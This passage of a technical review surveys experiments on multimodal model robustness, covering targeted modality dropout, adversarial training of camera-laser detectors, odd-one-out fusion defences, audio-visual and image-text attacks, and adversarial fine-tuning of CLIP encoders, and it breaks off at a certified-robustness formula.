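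*AMB-DSGDN* (2026), on recognising emotions in conversation, likewise drops the better-performing modalities more often. *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization* (2025) compares the benefit of this choice with the benefit of dropping any modality at all, on recognising actions from motion and sound. Average accuracy was 57.43% without dropout, 58.88% with a fixed rate of 0.5 and 59.48% with adaptive rates. Fixed-rate dropout thus accounted for about 70% of the total gain, and the adaptive rates did worse than the fixed one in one of the three tests.

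### Choosing the pattern that shifts the representation most

A training method can also choose which combination of modalities to drop. *Latent Space Guided Scenario Sampling for Multimodal Segmentation Under Missing Modalities* does this for networks that outline crops or trees in satellite and aerial images. The method starts from a network trained for 70 epochs with uniform dropout. For each combination of missing modalities, it measures distortion as the average squared difference between the network's shared internal representation with those modalities missing and with complete inputs. This measure doesn't use labels, so the method assumes that a large shift in the representation comes with a large loss.

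The distortions become sampling probabilities in three steps. A smoothing step gives similar scores to patterns with similar distortions. A softmax then converts the standardised scores $\bar r_k$ into probabilities, and the last step averages these with a uniform draw over the K patterns:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{2K} + \frac12\cdot\frac{e^{\bar r_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{\bar r_j/2}}$$

The network then trains for ten more passes with patterns drawn at these probabilities. With seven patterns, a uniform draw would give each a probability of 14%. The formula keeps every probability between 7% and 28%, so the most disruptive pattern appears at most about twice as often as before.

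Targeted sampling is a small change from uniform dropout, and it improved scores only slightly. The experiments compared it with ten more passes of uniform dropout on three image collections and three networks, using five-fold cross-validation. The score was intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the area that either covers. Across the 63 combinations of collection, network and pattern, targeted sampling scored higher in 50, the same in 4 and lower in 9, with an average gain of 0.003. Scores on complete inputs never fell and rose by 0.004 on average, even though these inputs have no distortion and so tend to be drawn less often.

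The gains were uneven. On the Potsdam aerial images, the CMX network gained 0.027 when the ordinary colour image was missing and lost 0.019 when the infrared image was missing. The published standard deviations, mostly between 0.25 and 0.5, are too large to reflect differences between training runs. They probably reflect differences between images, so they don't show whether an average gain of 0.003 would recur in a new run.

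### A robot that loses its cameras

The largest difference appeared in experiments on a real two-armed robot. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, on 100 human demonstrations of each of six tasks, such as closing a zipper or folding a towel. The policy's inputs were three cameras, a written instruction and the currents in the arm motors, which show how hard the arms are pushing against something.

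Their method measures how much the network depends on a modality by that modality's share of the total attention weight. Attention weights determine how the network combines pieces of its input. At each training step, the method finds the modality with the largest share, then blanks it in a random fraction of the examples at the next step. That fraction grows from zero to 60% and returns to zero before training ends. An entropy term in the loss also rewards dividing attention evenly among the three modalities.

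The comparison policy used the same dropout schedule but picked the modality at random and had no entropy term. Shikada and colleagues ran five trials per task, with all inputs available and again with a 10% chance of losing all cameras each time the policy planned its next short series of movements.

| Training | Successes, all inputs | Successes, intermittent vision loss | Final share of attention on vision |
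|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 | dominant |
| Random modality | 4 of 30 | not tested | 0.95 |
| Most-used modality, with entropy term | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0.37 |

If the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 2 and 15 successes less than once in 2,000 experiments. However, all trials of a method used the same trained policy, so the effect of a second training run is unknown. Results also differed between tasks, which the totals don't show. The targeted policy never closed the zipper, with or without vision loss, while the ordinary policy closed it in three of five trials with all inputs.

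The experiment doesn't show that choosing to drop the dominant modality made the difference. Before dropout began, the entropy term had already brought the attention shares of language, vision and motor currents to 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34. Dropout then pushed vision down to 0.19, but all three shares had returned to their earlier values by the end of training. The entropy term, which the random control lacked, could therefore account for all of the final balance. Attention is also an imperfect measure of how much the model depends on each modality, because the network mixes language and vision before it computes the shares.

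Too much practice without cameras does not explain why the random policy failed with all inputs present. At the peak rate, it lost vision in about 20% of examples, compared with about 31% for the targeted policy. It lost the written instruction far more often than the targeted policy, in 20% of examples against 3%, but nobody has tested whether that caused the failure.

Random removal can work well for robots if the designer chooses a suitable input to remove. *SLA* (2026) removes only the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, so that the policy can't just replay memorised movements. On 50 simulated tasks, removing this input from a random 25% of examples raised average success from 38.1% to 79.2%. Removal rates of 50%, 75% and 100% raised it to 53.9%, 61.9% and 56.7%. The random control's poor result on the two-armed robot therefore doesn't show that random dropout works badly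 in general.

### Collapsing a modality's representation

In about a fifth of training batches, *ModalImmune* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) leaves one modality out of the prediction and adds a penalty that pushes that modality's internal representation towards random noise. A bandit algorithm chooses the modality by trying the options repeatedly and coming to favour those with high rewards. The reward is the average squared change in the loss when the modality is removed, so a removal that lowers the loss counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

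The method was tested on judging sentiment in video clips from text, sound and images, with three training runs. On CMU-MOSI, it was right for 92.1% of clips with all three inputs, 91.2% with text alone, 70.2% with sound alone and 69.7% with images alone. The best competing method scored 87.4% with all three inputs, and no competitor exceeded 63.1% on the combination of inputs it handled worst.

These leads can't be credited to targeted collapse. ModalImmune also has a module that reconstructs missing inputs and a learned signature for each modality, and removing either lowered the average accuracy with missing inputs by 2.6 to 3.8 points. Fu and colleagues don't compare the bandit with a random choice of modality. Accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 81.7% when the weight of the collapse penalty was varied from 0.1 to 1.0.

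*AECF* (Chlon, Chlon and Awada, 2025) describes a teacher that selects masks to challenge the model's preferred modality, but the paper's printed training algorithm draws the masks at random, at a rate that rises over time. The good results with missing inputs are therefore not clear evidence that targeted selection helps.

### The average and the worst pattern

The ShapKO and latent-space experiments include scores for every pattern, so the average can be compared with the worst. The table gives the change from random to targeted dropout. The worst pattern is identified separately for each method as the one with the lowest score.

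| Method | Complete inputs | Average of seven patterns | Worst pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapKO, prostate scans (AUC) | +0.047 | +0.019 | −0.022 |
| Latent-space sampling, mean of nine settings (intersection over union) | +0.004 | +0.003 | −0.002 |

In both cases the average score rose and the score on the worst pattern fell slightly. The falls are small enough to be noise, but a worst-case method should raise the worst score, and there is no sign of that here. Nizam and colleagues acknowledge that ShapKO aims for good average performance and may not favour the worst pattern. A Shapley value is an average, and dropping the strongest modality more often differs from training on the pattern with the highest loss. For latent-space sampling, the lowest score rose in five of the nine settings, stayed the same in one and fell in three.

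Wu and colleagues describe a rule for minimising the highest loss directly. Each pattern m has a weight $\lambda_m$ in the training loss. The rule regularly multiplies this weight by $e^{\gamma L_m}$, where $L_m$ is the loss on that pattern and γ sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Patterns with high losses soon dominate training. The standard method of this kind that lowered accuracy for hospital patients with only laboratory values had mixed results on two other datasets. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it raised the lowest accuracy among the patterns Wu and colleagues list from 66.7% to 73.2% on eye examinations, but lowered it from 70.7% to 69.7% on breast scans.

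### What an attacker can still do

The experiments on ShapKO, latent-space sampling and the robot only removed inputs. Fu and colleagues also damaged some of their test clips with blur, background noise and spelling errors, which lowered ModalImmune's average accuracy with missing inputs from 81.5% to 80.6%. They don't state how many clips they damaged, so the small drop is hard to interpret. None of the four methods was tested on perturbations optimised against the model.

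Good results when a modality is removed would not show how these models behave under attack, because the modality that matters most may not be the easiest to attack. In the linear toy model with 1,000 weak coordinates per modality, changing each coordinate of one modality by 0.03 turned a total of 20y into −10y. If the other modality instead carried its 10y in a single coordinate equal to y, with a weight of 10, the two would still have equal Shapley values, but the same attack on that coordinate would lower the total only to 19.7y. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) found that PGD attacks of equal strength did more damage through some modalities than through others in trained networks.

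Balancing the modalities can help an attacker. If a robot that relied mostly on its cameras comes to rely equally on cameras and motor currents, false camera images may mislead it less, but false current readings may mislead it more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which input an attacker can reach, and a drop rate based on usefulness doesn't reflect that.

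## Experiments on adversarial training of multimodal models

Adversarial training can make a multimodal model less accurate under the same kind of attack used in training. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this in detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner.

They started from YOLOv4, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image, and trained it to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They turned each laser scan into two maps aligned with the camera image. One gives the depth at each pixel, and the other gives the distance from that pixel to the nearest real measurement. Their early-fusion detector reads the colour image and both maps as a single five-channel image. Their late-fusion detector processes the image and the maps in separate networks and joins the features just before it draws the boxes.

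On unaltered driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, mean average precision was 0.361 for early fusion, 0.350 for late fusion, 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the scanner alone. Both fusion detectors also withstood attacks on one sensor better than the single-sensor detectors did. Early fusion did better than late fusion when the attacker could change the whole image.

### Training on attacks against one sensor or both

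During training, the simulated attacker could change each pixel's colour values by up to 2 levels or move each laser point by up to 0.3 metres. It could alter either the whole input or only the parts inside the boxes around cars. Changing only those parts is closer to what someone could do by tampering with a real car.

Training on whole-image attacks cut the early-fusion detector's precision on clean inputs by 45%, from 0.361 to 0.200. It also lowered precision under image attacks, except very strong ones, where every detector did badly. The same training made late fusion more robust, but only to whole-image attacks.

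Training on whole-scan attacks helped early fusion resist them, and precision on clean inputs fell only to 0.301. But when the attacker could move only the points on cars, the undefended detector outperformed every adversarially trained version.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on KITTI, another collection of driving scenes, and added AVOD, a detector designed for cameras and laser scanners. The table gives precision without an attack.

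| Attack used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD (cars only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, cars only | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole laser scan | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Laser scan, cars only | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, whole inputs | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

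Every kind of adversarial training lowered precision on clean inputs, but training on car-only attacks always lowered it less than training on whole-input attacks. Training on whole-image attacks lowered the early-fusion model's clean precision by 14% on KITTI and 45% on Waymo. The KITTI detectors started from parameters trained on Waymo, which may explain part of the difference.

Adversarial training on one sensor also weakened the detector against attacks on the other. The loss was severe when the detector trained on whole-image attacks and then faced attacks on the laser scan. It was milder when the detector trained on scan attacks and then faced image attacks, and late fusion trained on car-only scan attacks showed no such loss.

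Training on both sensors at once reduced these problems but added little robustness. Early fusion did slightly better than the undefended detector under whole-image and whole-scan attacks. Late fusion still did worse than its undefended version under image attacks, and all the jointly trained detectors did worse when the attacker moved only the points on cars. Joint training on car-only attacks almost always worked better than joint training on whole-input attacks, even against whole-input attacks.

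### Why the training backfired

Wang and colleagues think the detectors overfitted to an unrealistically strong attack. A whole-image attack also changes the background, so the detector learns to guard against changes far from any car and becomes too cautious. In one of their examples, a detector trained this way draws a box much larger than the car. The box contains the car but doesn't show where the car ends, and a self-driving system needs that information.

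The better results from car-only training fit this explanation, but it doesn't explain why fusion made robustness worse. The camera-only detector had the same whole-image training and became more robust to moderate image attacks. The fusion detectors may have lost robustness to attacks on the laser scan because they learned to rely less on the camera and more on the scan. But that should have made image attacks less harmful, and for early fusion they became more harmful.

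The way Wang and colleagues generated attacks during training may also have contributed. To save computation, they took one gradient step per training example instead of the several steps of PGD. One-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model resists one-step attacks but fails against multi-step ones. Because they tested with PGD, such overfitting would have shown up as poor robustness. It can't be the whole explanation, since the camera-only detector benefited from one-step training.

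Whole-image training did help against a weaker attack. When Wang and colleagues computed the perturbation on a camera-only detector and then applied it to the fusion detector, the trained version was clearly more robust than the undefended one. An attacker who can't inspect the fusion detector might have to use this method.

### Finding the modality that disagrees

Another approach is to check whether the sensors' readings agree. Zhou and colleagues recommend this for systems with a camera and radar, after testing five designs against eight kinds of camera perturbation and three kinds of radar perturbation. Radar perturbations did much less damage than camera perturbations because the designs relied mainly on the camera and already filtered out doubtful radar points.

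Yang and colleagues had earlier built a defence that compares modalities. It keeps the feature extractors of an ordinary model fixed and replaces the step that combines their outputs:

1. An odd-one-out network reads the features from all M modalities. It outputs M + 1 probabilities, one for each modality being inconsistent with the rest and one for all of them agreeing.
2. M + 1 small fusion networks read the same features. Each of the first M leaves out a different modality, and the last uses them all.
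3. The fusion layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities from step 1:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{M+1} o_i\, e_i$$

where $o_i$ is a probability, $e_i$ is the output of the matching fusion network, and z goes on to the layers that make the prediction.

During training, each modality is attacked in turn using PGD with full access to the defence. The new parts learn both to predict correctly and to identify the attacked modality. This needs no extra labelling, because the training procedure determines which modality is attacked.

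Yang and colleagues tested the defence on three tasks, each with three modalities. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of 39,596 video clips filmed by people as they cook, the model identifies the action, such as cutting an onion, from images, motion and sound. On KITTI, it detects cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image, a laser depth map and a depth map computed from two cameras. On CMU-MOSI, it classifies a speaker's opinion of a film as positive or negative from text, video and sound.

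| Task and attacked modality | Standard model | Defended model | Model trained without that modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, images | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Kitchen actions, motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Kitchen actions, sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars, camera image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars, laser depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars, stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Film opinions, sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
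| Film opinions, video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Film opinions, text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The scores are average precision for cars and percentage accuracy for the other tasks. Without an attack, the standard models scored 30.2, 93.5 and 79.8 on the three tasks, and the defended models scored 31.4, 90.6 and 82.0.

An attack on any one modality reduced the standard model's accuracy on kitchen actions from 30.2% to zero, although the other two modalities were enough to reach 21.9% to 25.6% accuracy. With the defence, accuracy under attack was 77% to 93% of that of a model trained without the attacked modality.

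The odd-one-out network accounts for much of this gain. Yang and colleagues trained two older fusion designs, a gating network and the latent ensemble layer, on attacks against single modalities, and neither exceeded 14.3% accuracy on kitchen actions under attack. When they replaced the odd-one-out network with a random choice, accuracy on kitchen actions fell back to zero. On film opinions, however, the random version scored 74.5%, 61.7% and 63.0% under attacks on sound, video and text. Most of the gain on film opinions seems to come from training on attacks, and much less from detecting the altered modality.

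### Turning a corrupted input into a missing one

If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability of 1 to the camera image being the altered input, the fusion network that excludes the camera gets a weight of 1. The altered pixels then don't affect the prediction, so the attack does no more harm than losing the camera would. Modality dropout trains a model to cope with a missing camera, but not to detect when the camera's input should be excluded.

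The defence therefore needs redundant inputs, as modality dropout does. The intact modalities must be enough for a good prediction, and they must also share enough information to show which modality was attacked. On KITTI, models using a single modality detected cars with a precision of 87.0 to 92.9, close to the 93.5 from all three. The odd-one-out network correctly identified the attacked modality in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases.

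The inputs overlap less on EPIC-Kitchens, where single modalities reached 12.1% to 19.0% accuracy on actions, compared with 30.2% for all three together. The odd-one-out network identified the attacked modality in 73.4% to 88.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged a modality in a third of unaltered clips. These false alarms didn't lower clean accuracy, probably because the remaining modalities usually led to the same answer. Missed attacks do more harm because the altered features are then used in the prediction.

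As in the toy model, the defence needs at least three modalities to identify the altered one. It also assumes that the attacker alters only one. Two altered modalities that agree with each other could make the intact one look altered.

Freezing the extractors limits the loss of clean accuracy. The 2.9-point loss on KITTI cars may be due to chance. Over three splits of the validation data, with equal amounts of training, the standard model scored 92.8 and the defended one 91.3, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.7. Freezing the extractors also saves computation on KITTI, where the new parts contain 3.3% of the parameters. On EPIC-Kitchens, however, the fusion network has 57.9 million parameters and the extractors have 30.8 million.

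Yang and colleagues also tried adversarial training of the entire model on film opinions. The resulting model had a clean accuracy of only 61.2%, compared with 82.0% for their defence, but scored 69.9% to 74.4% under attack. A worst-case attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under such an attack can't be higher than clean accuracy. The search must have missed harmful changes, possibly because the model had adapted to perturbed inputs. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much end-to-end adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

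They also tested action recognition from three video frames, one of which an attacker had altered. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 20.8% with early fusion, but only from 73.0% to 62.0% with late fusion. They suggest that early fusion lets the altered frame distort the features of the intact ones. These results also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. The late-fusion model here averaged separate outputs, whereas Wang and colleagues' late-fusion detector processed the joined features further, so an altered input had more chances to affect the result. The tasks differed too, and neither study shows which kind of fusion is safer in general.

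### Penalising the most vulnerable modality

Training can also give more attention to the modality through which an attack does most damage. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, which appeared in November 2025, proposes a method called VARMAT that estimates this damage from the gradient of the loss. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_m \delta_m \cdot \nabla_{x_m} L$$

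where $x_m$ holds the features of modality m. The most harmful perturbation of a given length points along the gradient, so it raises the loss by about its length times the gradient's length. VARMAT lets the attacker change each modality in proportion to the size of its features, which gives the measure

$$v_m = \|x_m\| \cdot \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|$$

Suppose the sound features have length 10 and a gradient of length 0.5, while the text features have length 1 and a gradient of length 2. The vulnerabilities are 5 for sound and 2 for text. A 10% change to the sound features would raise the loss by about 0.5, and the same percentage change to the text features would raise it by about 0.2. Computing these values takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

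The method then adds a penalty to ordinary adversarial training:

$$L_{penalty} = \beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|$$

The penalty is largest for modalities with steep gradients, so training reduces those gradients most. The penalty omits the factor $\|x_m\|$ because a model could otherwise lower it by shrinking its features towards zero, which would lose the information in them.

The experiments used three datasets. CMU-MOSEI covers sentiment and UR-FUNNY covers humour, both with text, video and sound, and AVMNIST covers digit recognition from images and sound. The table shows results for FGSM-EP, one of the four training methods tested. FGSM-EP is a one-step method that reuses perturbations from earlier passes through the data. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under a PGD attack at the larger of two test radii.

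| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | With the VARMAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 77.9 / 0.0 | 79.1 / 63.8 | 78.1 / 68.6 |
| UR-FUNNY | 64.6 / 5.2 | 64.3 / 49.4 | 62.8 / 57.2 |
| AVMNIST | 69.0 / 0.1 | 67.7 / 0.4 | 62.2 / 11.1 |

Across the four training methods and three datasets, the penalty raised accuracy under this attack by 1.3 to 18.3 points. The gains the paper highlights, 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 points, are the largest on each dataset across several kinds of attack. The penalty changed clean accuracy by about a point at most on CMU-MOSEI, but on AVMNIST the defended model in the table lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy and still misclassified almost nine in ten digits under attack.

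About half of the examples in UR-FUNNY are humorous, so a model that gives the same answer every time would score about 50% under any attack. The penalty raised accuracy under attack from about 50% to 57.2%.

Unlike the single-sensor training of Wang and colleagues, VARMAT strengthened the most vulnerable modality on CMU-MOSEI without weakening the others. Training on attacks against only the most vulnerable modality worked less well, with accuracy under attack of 51.9% to 65.0%, compared with 65.6% to 68.6% for the penalty on all modalities.

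These attacks change the features inside the model instead of pixels, sound samples or words. This lets the researchers measure the size of a change in the same way for very different modalities. But a real attacker changes the raw input, where a tiny change can cause a large change in the features. Robustness to feature changes up to a given size therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to even small changes in pixels.

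One check on CMU-MOSEI shows how much accuracy can differ between attacks on features and attacks on raw inputs. The paper applied a similar attack directly to the inputs, with a fifth of the earlier relative radius. Accuracy was 50.0% for the FGSM-EP model with the penalty, but 9.6% for a model with the same penalty and a simpler training method, FGSM-RS, which had scored 68.5% under the feature attack. A variant that penalised the full product $v_m$ fell from 75.8% under the feature attack to 7.2% under the input attack. Some of these perturbed inputs may lie outside the range of real data. The check also omits models trained without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether VARMAT helps against attacks on raw inputs.

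### Attacks on sound and video

Adding a second modality can make a model easier to attack. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) trained networks to recognise 11 musical instruments (MIT-MUSIC) and 27 human activities (Kinetics-Sounds) from sound and video, then attacked the networks with PGD.

| Model and attack | MIT-MUSIC accuracy | Kinetics-Sounds accuracy |
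|---|---|---|
| Sound and video, no attack | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| Sound and video, attack on sound | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Sound and video, attack on video | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Sound and video, attack on both | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Video only, no attack | 81.7% | 66.1% |
| Sound only, no attack | 59.6% | 36.0% |

Attacking only the sound cut an audio-visual network's accuracy on instruments to 13.5%, while a video-only network reached 81.7%. Adding sound had improved accuracy by 6.8 points without an attack, but it also let an attacker override the video.

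Instead of training on attacks, the defence adds a loss that keeps the sound and video features dissimilar, so that each modality's features form compact groups. It also rebuilds each incoming feature vector as a combination of a few stored vectors from clean training clips, which removes some of the perturbation. On instruments, the defence raised accuracy from 51.9% to 73.1% under an attack on sound, from 45.2% to 53.9% under an attack on video, and from 15.4% to 42.3% under an attack on both. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.4%. But these attacks took only a single gradient step, and PGD had done far more damage to the undefended network, so the defence would probably protect less well against a determined attacker than these figures suggest.

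Tian and Xu also warn that a defence can appear robust because it has stopped using one modality. PCL, a method designed for images, had mostly learned to ignore the sound, so it kept 81.7% accuracy on instruments when they attacked the sound. Its clean accuracy was only 83.7%, close to that of the video-only network, and an attack on the video cut its accuracy to 37.5%, below that of the undefended network. The theory of adversarial training predicts this kind of result when the training gives a weaker modality no weight. Averaging over several attacks can hide the problem, which a test with the video missing would expose.

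Standard adversarial training brought little benefit in a much larger experiment. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) used AudioSet, a collection of two million short YouTube clips covering 527 kinds of sound event. They measured mean average precision with and without a PGD attack on both modalities.

| Training | No attack | Attack on sound and video |
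|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.427 | 0.182 |
| Adversarial | 0.397 | 0.199 |
| Mix-up | 0.424 | 0.234 |

Adversarial training lowered the model's score by 0.030 without an attack and raised it by only 0.017 under attack. Mix-up, which trains on blends of two clips and their labels, gained three times as much under attack and lost almost nothing without one. It also takes less compute because it doesn't have to search for attacks. Li and colleagues chose which clips to blend by how tightly the examples of each class cluster, to smooth the boundaries between classes. On Kinetics-Sounds, the same method raised a network's accuracy under attack from 5.0% to only 15.2%, so it is far from a complete defence.

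Adversarial training may help less when it uses a narrow range of attacks. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) tries to prevent overfitting to one attack by training on two. One exploits the similarity of neighbouring frames, and the other makes sound and video disagree. At each training step, the method also keeps only a random subset of the frames and applies dropout inside the network. It raises and lowers the frame-sampling and dropout rates in cycles.

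### Attacks on the link between image and text

An attacker can also break the connection between modalities by deleting a few well-chosen pieces of the input. For example, answering a question about what a person in a photograph is holding depends on matching the question to one small part of the picture. *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack called MUROAN, which looks for the parts whose removal most disturbs the model's combined representation.

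An attack that removes parts of the input fooled Pythia, a model that answers questions about pictures, on every example tested, and removed only 1.16% of the input on average. On hateful memes, it fooled a model called MMBT in 83% of cases and removed 5.7% of the input. A conventional attack that makes small changes to the image succeeded in 80% of cases with Pythia and 47% with MMBT, and altered more than 90% of the input points.

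Vishwamitra and colleagues then tried to defend MMBT with adversarial training. They generated 247 altered memes, added them to the original data and retrained the model from scratch. It classified almost all of the altered memes correctly, but new attacks of the same kind still fooled it.

This is a small test of a weak form of adversarial training. The 247 examples stayed fixed, so the model could memorise them, whereas the standard method computes new ones throughout training. The study also gives no success rate for the new attacks. Even the standard method would offer no guarantee if it covered only small changes, because deletions usually exceed the radius ε. Some of the errors may also be unavoidable, because no model can get the answer from the input if the attack hides the object that the question is about.

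### The cost in clean accuracy since 2025

Recent work on vision-language models shows that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy only slightly on average but severely on particular tasks. Most of this work concerns CLIP, a model trained on web data to match images with text. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a list of class names. Many chatbots that read images, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder to turn an image into features for the language model.

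Unprotected CLIP has almost no resistance to attack. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that its accuracy averaged 62.03% over 14 image datasets but fell to 0.05% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. FARE, a well-known adversarial fine-tuning method, keeps the fine-tuned encoder's features close to the original encoder's. Its clean accuracy averaged 59.45%, a loss of 2.6 points. The change on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 9.6.

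The loss can be much larger on images unlike those used for fine-tuning. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) took three encoders that had been fine-tuned on small photographs of everyday objects and tested them on satellite images from the EuroSAT collection.

| Encoder | No attack | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 42.6% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 16.4% | 12.0% |
| PMG | 18.1% | 12.5% |
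| FARE | 21.1% | 10.7% |

EuroSAT has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Adversarial training cut clean accuracy by at least half and left the encoders barely better than guessing under attack. The paper's own method does not change CLIP's parameters and instead adds a counter-perturbation to each image at test time. Its accuracy was 53.5% without an attack and 20.2% with one.

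Newer training methods reduce the average loss of clean accuracy. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports clean accuracy 2.5% higher than FARE's on average, which narrows the gap to the original CLIP. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* computes attacks on captioned web images similar to CLIP's original training data and penalises large shifts in the features. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also protects the text encoder. This raised accuracy under text attacks by more than 9.9 points on every model and dataset tested, though the models robust in both domains still lost some clean accuracy on images.

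Adversarial training can make a chatbot's descriptions of images less precise. *AdPO* (2025) found that LLaVA answered questions about unaltered images most accurately and in the most detail with the original CLIP encoder, while with FARE its answers had missing details or small mistakes. AdPO instead trains the encoder with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better outputs over worse ones, and reports strong results both with and without attacks.

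Staying close to the original encoder also limits how robust a model can become. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compared FARE with much larger encoders that had been adversarially trained on a large scale. FARE had the best clean results among the robust encoders, but the large ones came close. Image captions were scored by CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, the best large encoder scored 76.59, more than twice FARE's score.

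Model size and training data therefore affect the trade-off, but increasing both takes a lot of compute. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training to CLIP from the start, on about a billion image-text pairs from the web, and again while LLaVA learns to follow instructions. To limit the compute needed, it begins with small images and two-step attacks and moves to larger images and four-step attacks only at the end.

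Differences in image resolution can distort comparisons between such encoders. The published versions of FARE and a similar method used images of 224 by 224 pixels, so *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) retrained both at 336 by 336. The trade-off remains a central problem in adversarial training even with better methods, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026). That paper tries to improve the trade-off by computing attacks against several detailed descriptions of each image instead of one short label.

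## Experiments that test missing, noisy and attacked inputs together

Most studies train a model for one kind of fault and test it on the same kind, so their results don't show how it copes with the others. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, come closest to a direct comparison. They trained audio-visual networks against attacks and for missing inputs, then removed each input in turn and attacked both. They also proposed a method of their own, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), based on a formula that can be applied to both deletion and attack. (It is unrelated to odd-one-out fusion, although the first authors share a surname.)

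### One formula for deletion and attack

The formula applies to a network that has a separate encoder for each modality and adds up their evidence in a linear classifier. With two modalities, the lead of the correct class y over a wrong class j is

$$h_y - h_j = c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta$$

Here $\zeta_m$ is the margin of modality m, the distance between its features and the boundary that separates the two classes. The fusion weight $c_m$ determines how much that margin counts, and β is a constant. The prediction is correct as long as y scores higher than every other class.

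The sensitivity $\tau_m$ is the most that a margin can change when the input moves by one unit of Euclidean distance. An attacker who changes modality m by a distance $\|\delta_m\|$ therefore lowers the lead by at most $c_m\tau_m\|\delta_m\|$. If the attacker changes both modalities, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the total:

$$c_1\tau_1\|\delta_1\| + c_2\tau_2\|\delta_2\| \;\le\; \sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2 + (c_2\tau_2)^2}\;\|\delta\|$$

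The prediction can't change until this total reaches the lead, so it is safe against any perturbation shorter than

$$r = \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2 + (c_2\tau_2)^2}}$$

If the attacker can change only the first modality, the denominator is $c_1\tau_1$. With more than two classes, one computes r for every wrong class and takes the smallest.

Suppose there are two classes, both margins are 1, the fusion weights are 2 and 1, the sensitivities are 3 and 1, and β is zero.

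| Input | First modality adds | Second modality adds | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| First modality's contribution deleted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second modality's contribution deleted | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Largest possible effect of moving the first modality by 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The prediction stays the same if either contribution is removed. But for changes in the first modality, the formula certifies it only up to a radius of 3/(2 × 3) = 0.5, compared with 3 for the second. A change of 0.5 can move the first margin from 1 to −0.5, while deletion only moves it to 0. The radius is a lower limit, so a particular network may withstand larger attacks.

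Training for missing modalities raises the margins but does not limit the sensitivities. If it doubled both margins and both sensitivities, the lead after losing the first contribution would rise from 1 to 2, but every certified radius would stay the same.

Yang and colleagues also use the formula to explain why attacks on one modality often work much better than attacks on another. A network that relies mainly on sound learns little from video, so its video margin stays small. It also gives sound a large fusion weight, which magnifies any change an attacker makes to the sound.

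CRMT counters this in two steps. It first trains the network with an extra loss that enlarges the smaller margins. It then adjusts only the fusion weights to raise the average certified radius. Neither step removes inputs or searches for attacks, but CRMT can be combined with adversarial training.

### Both kinds of training on the same clips

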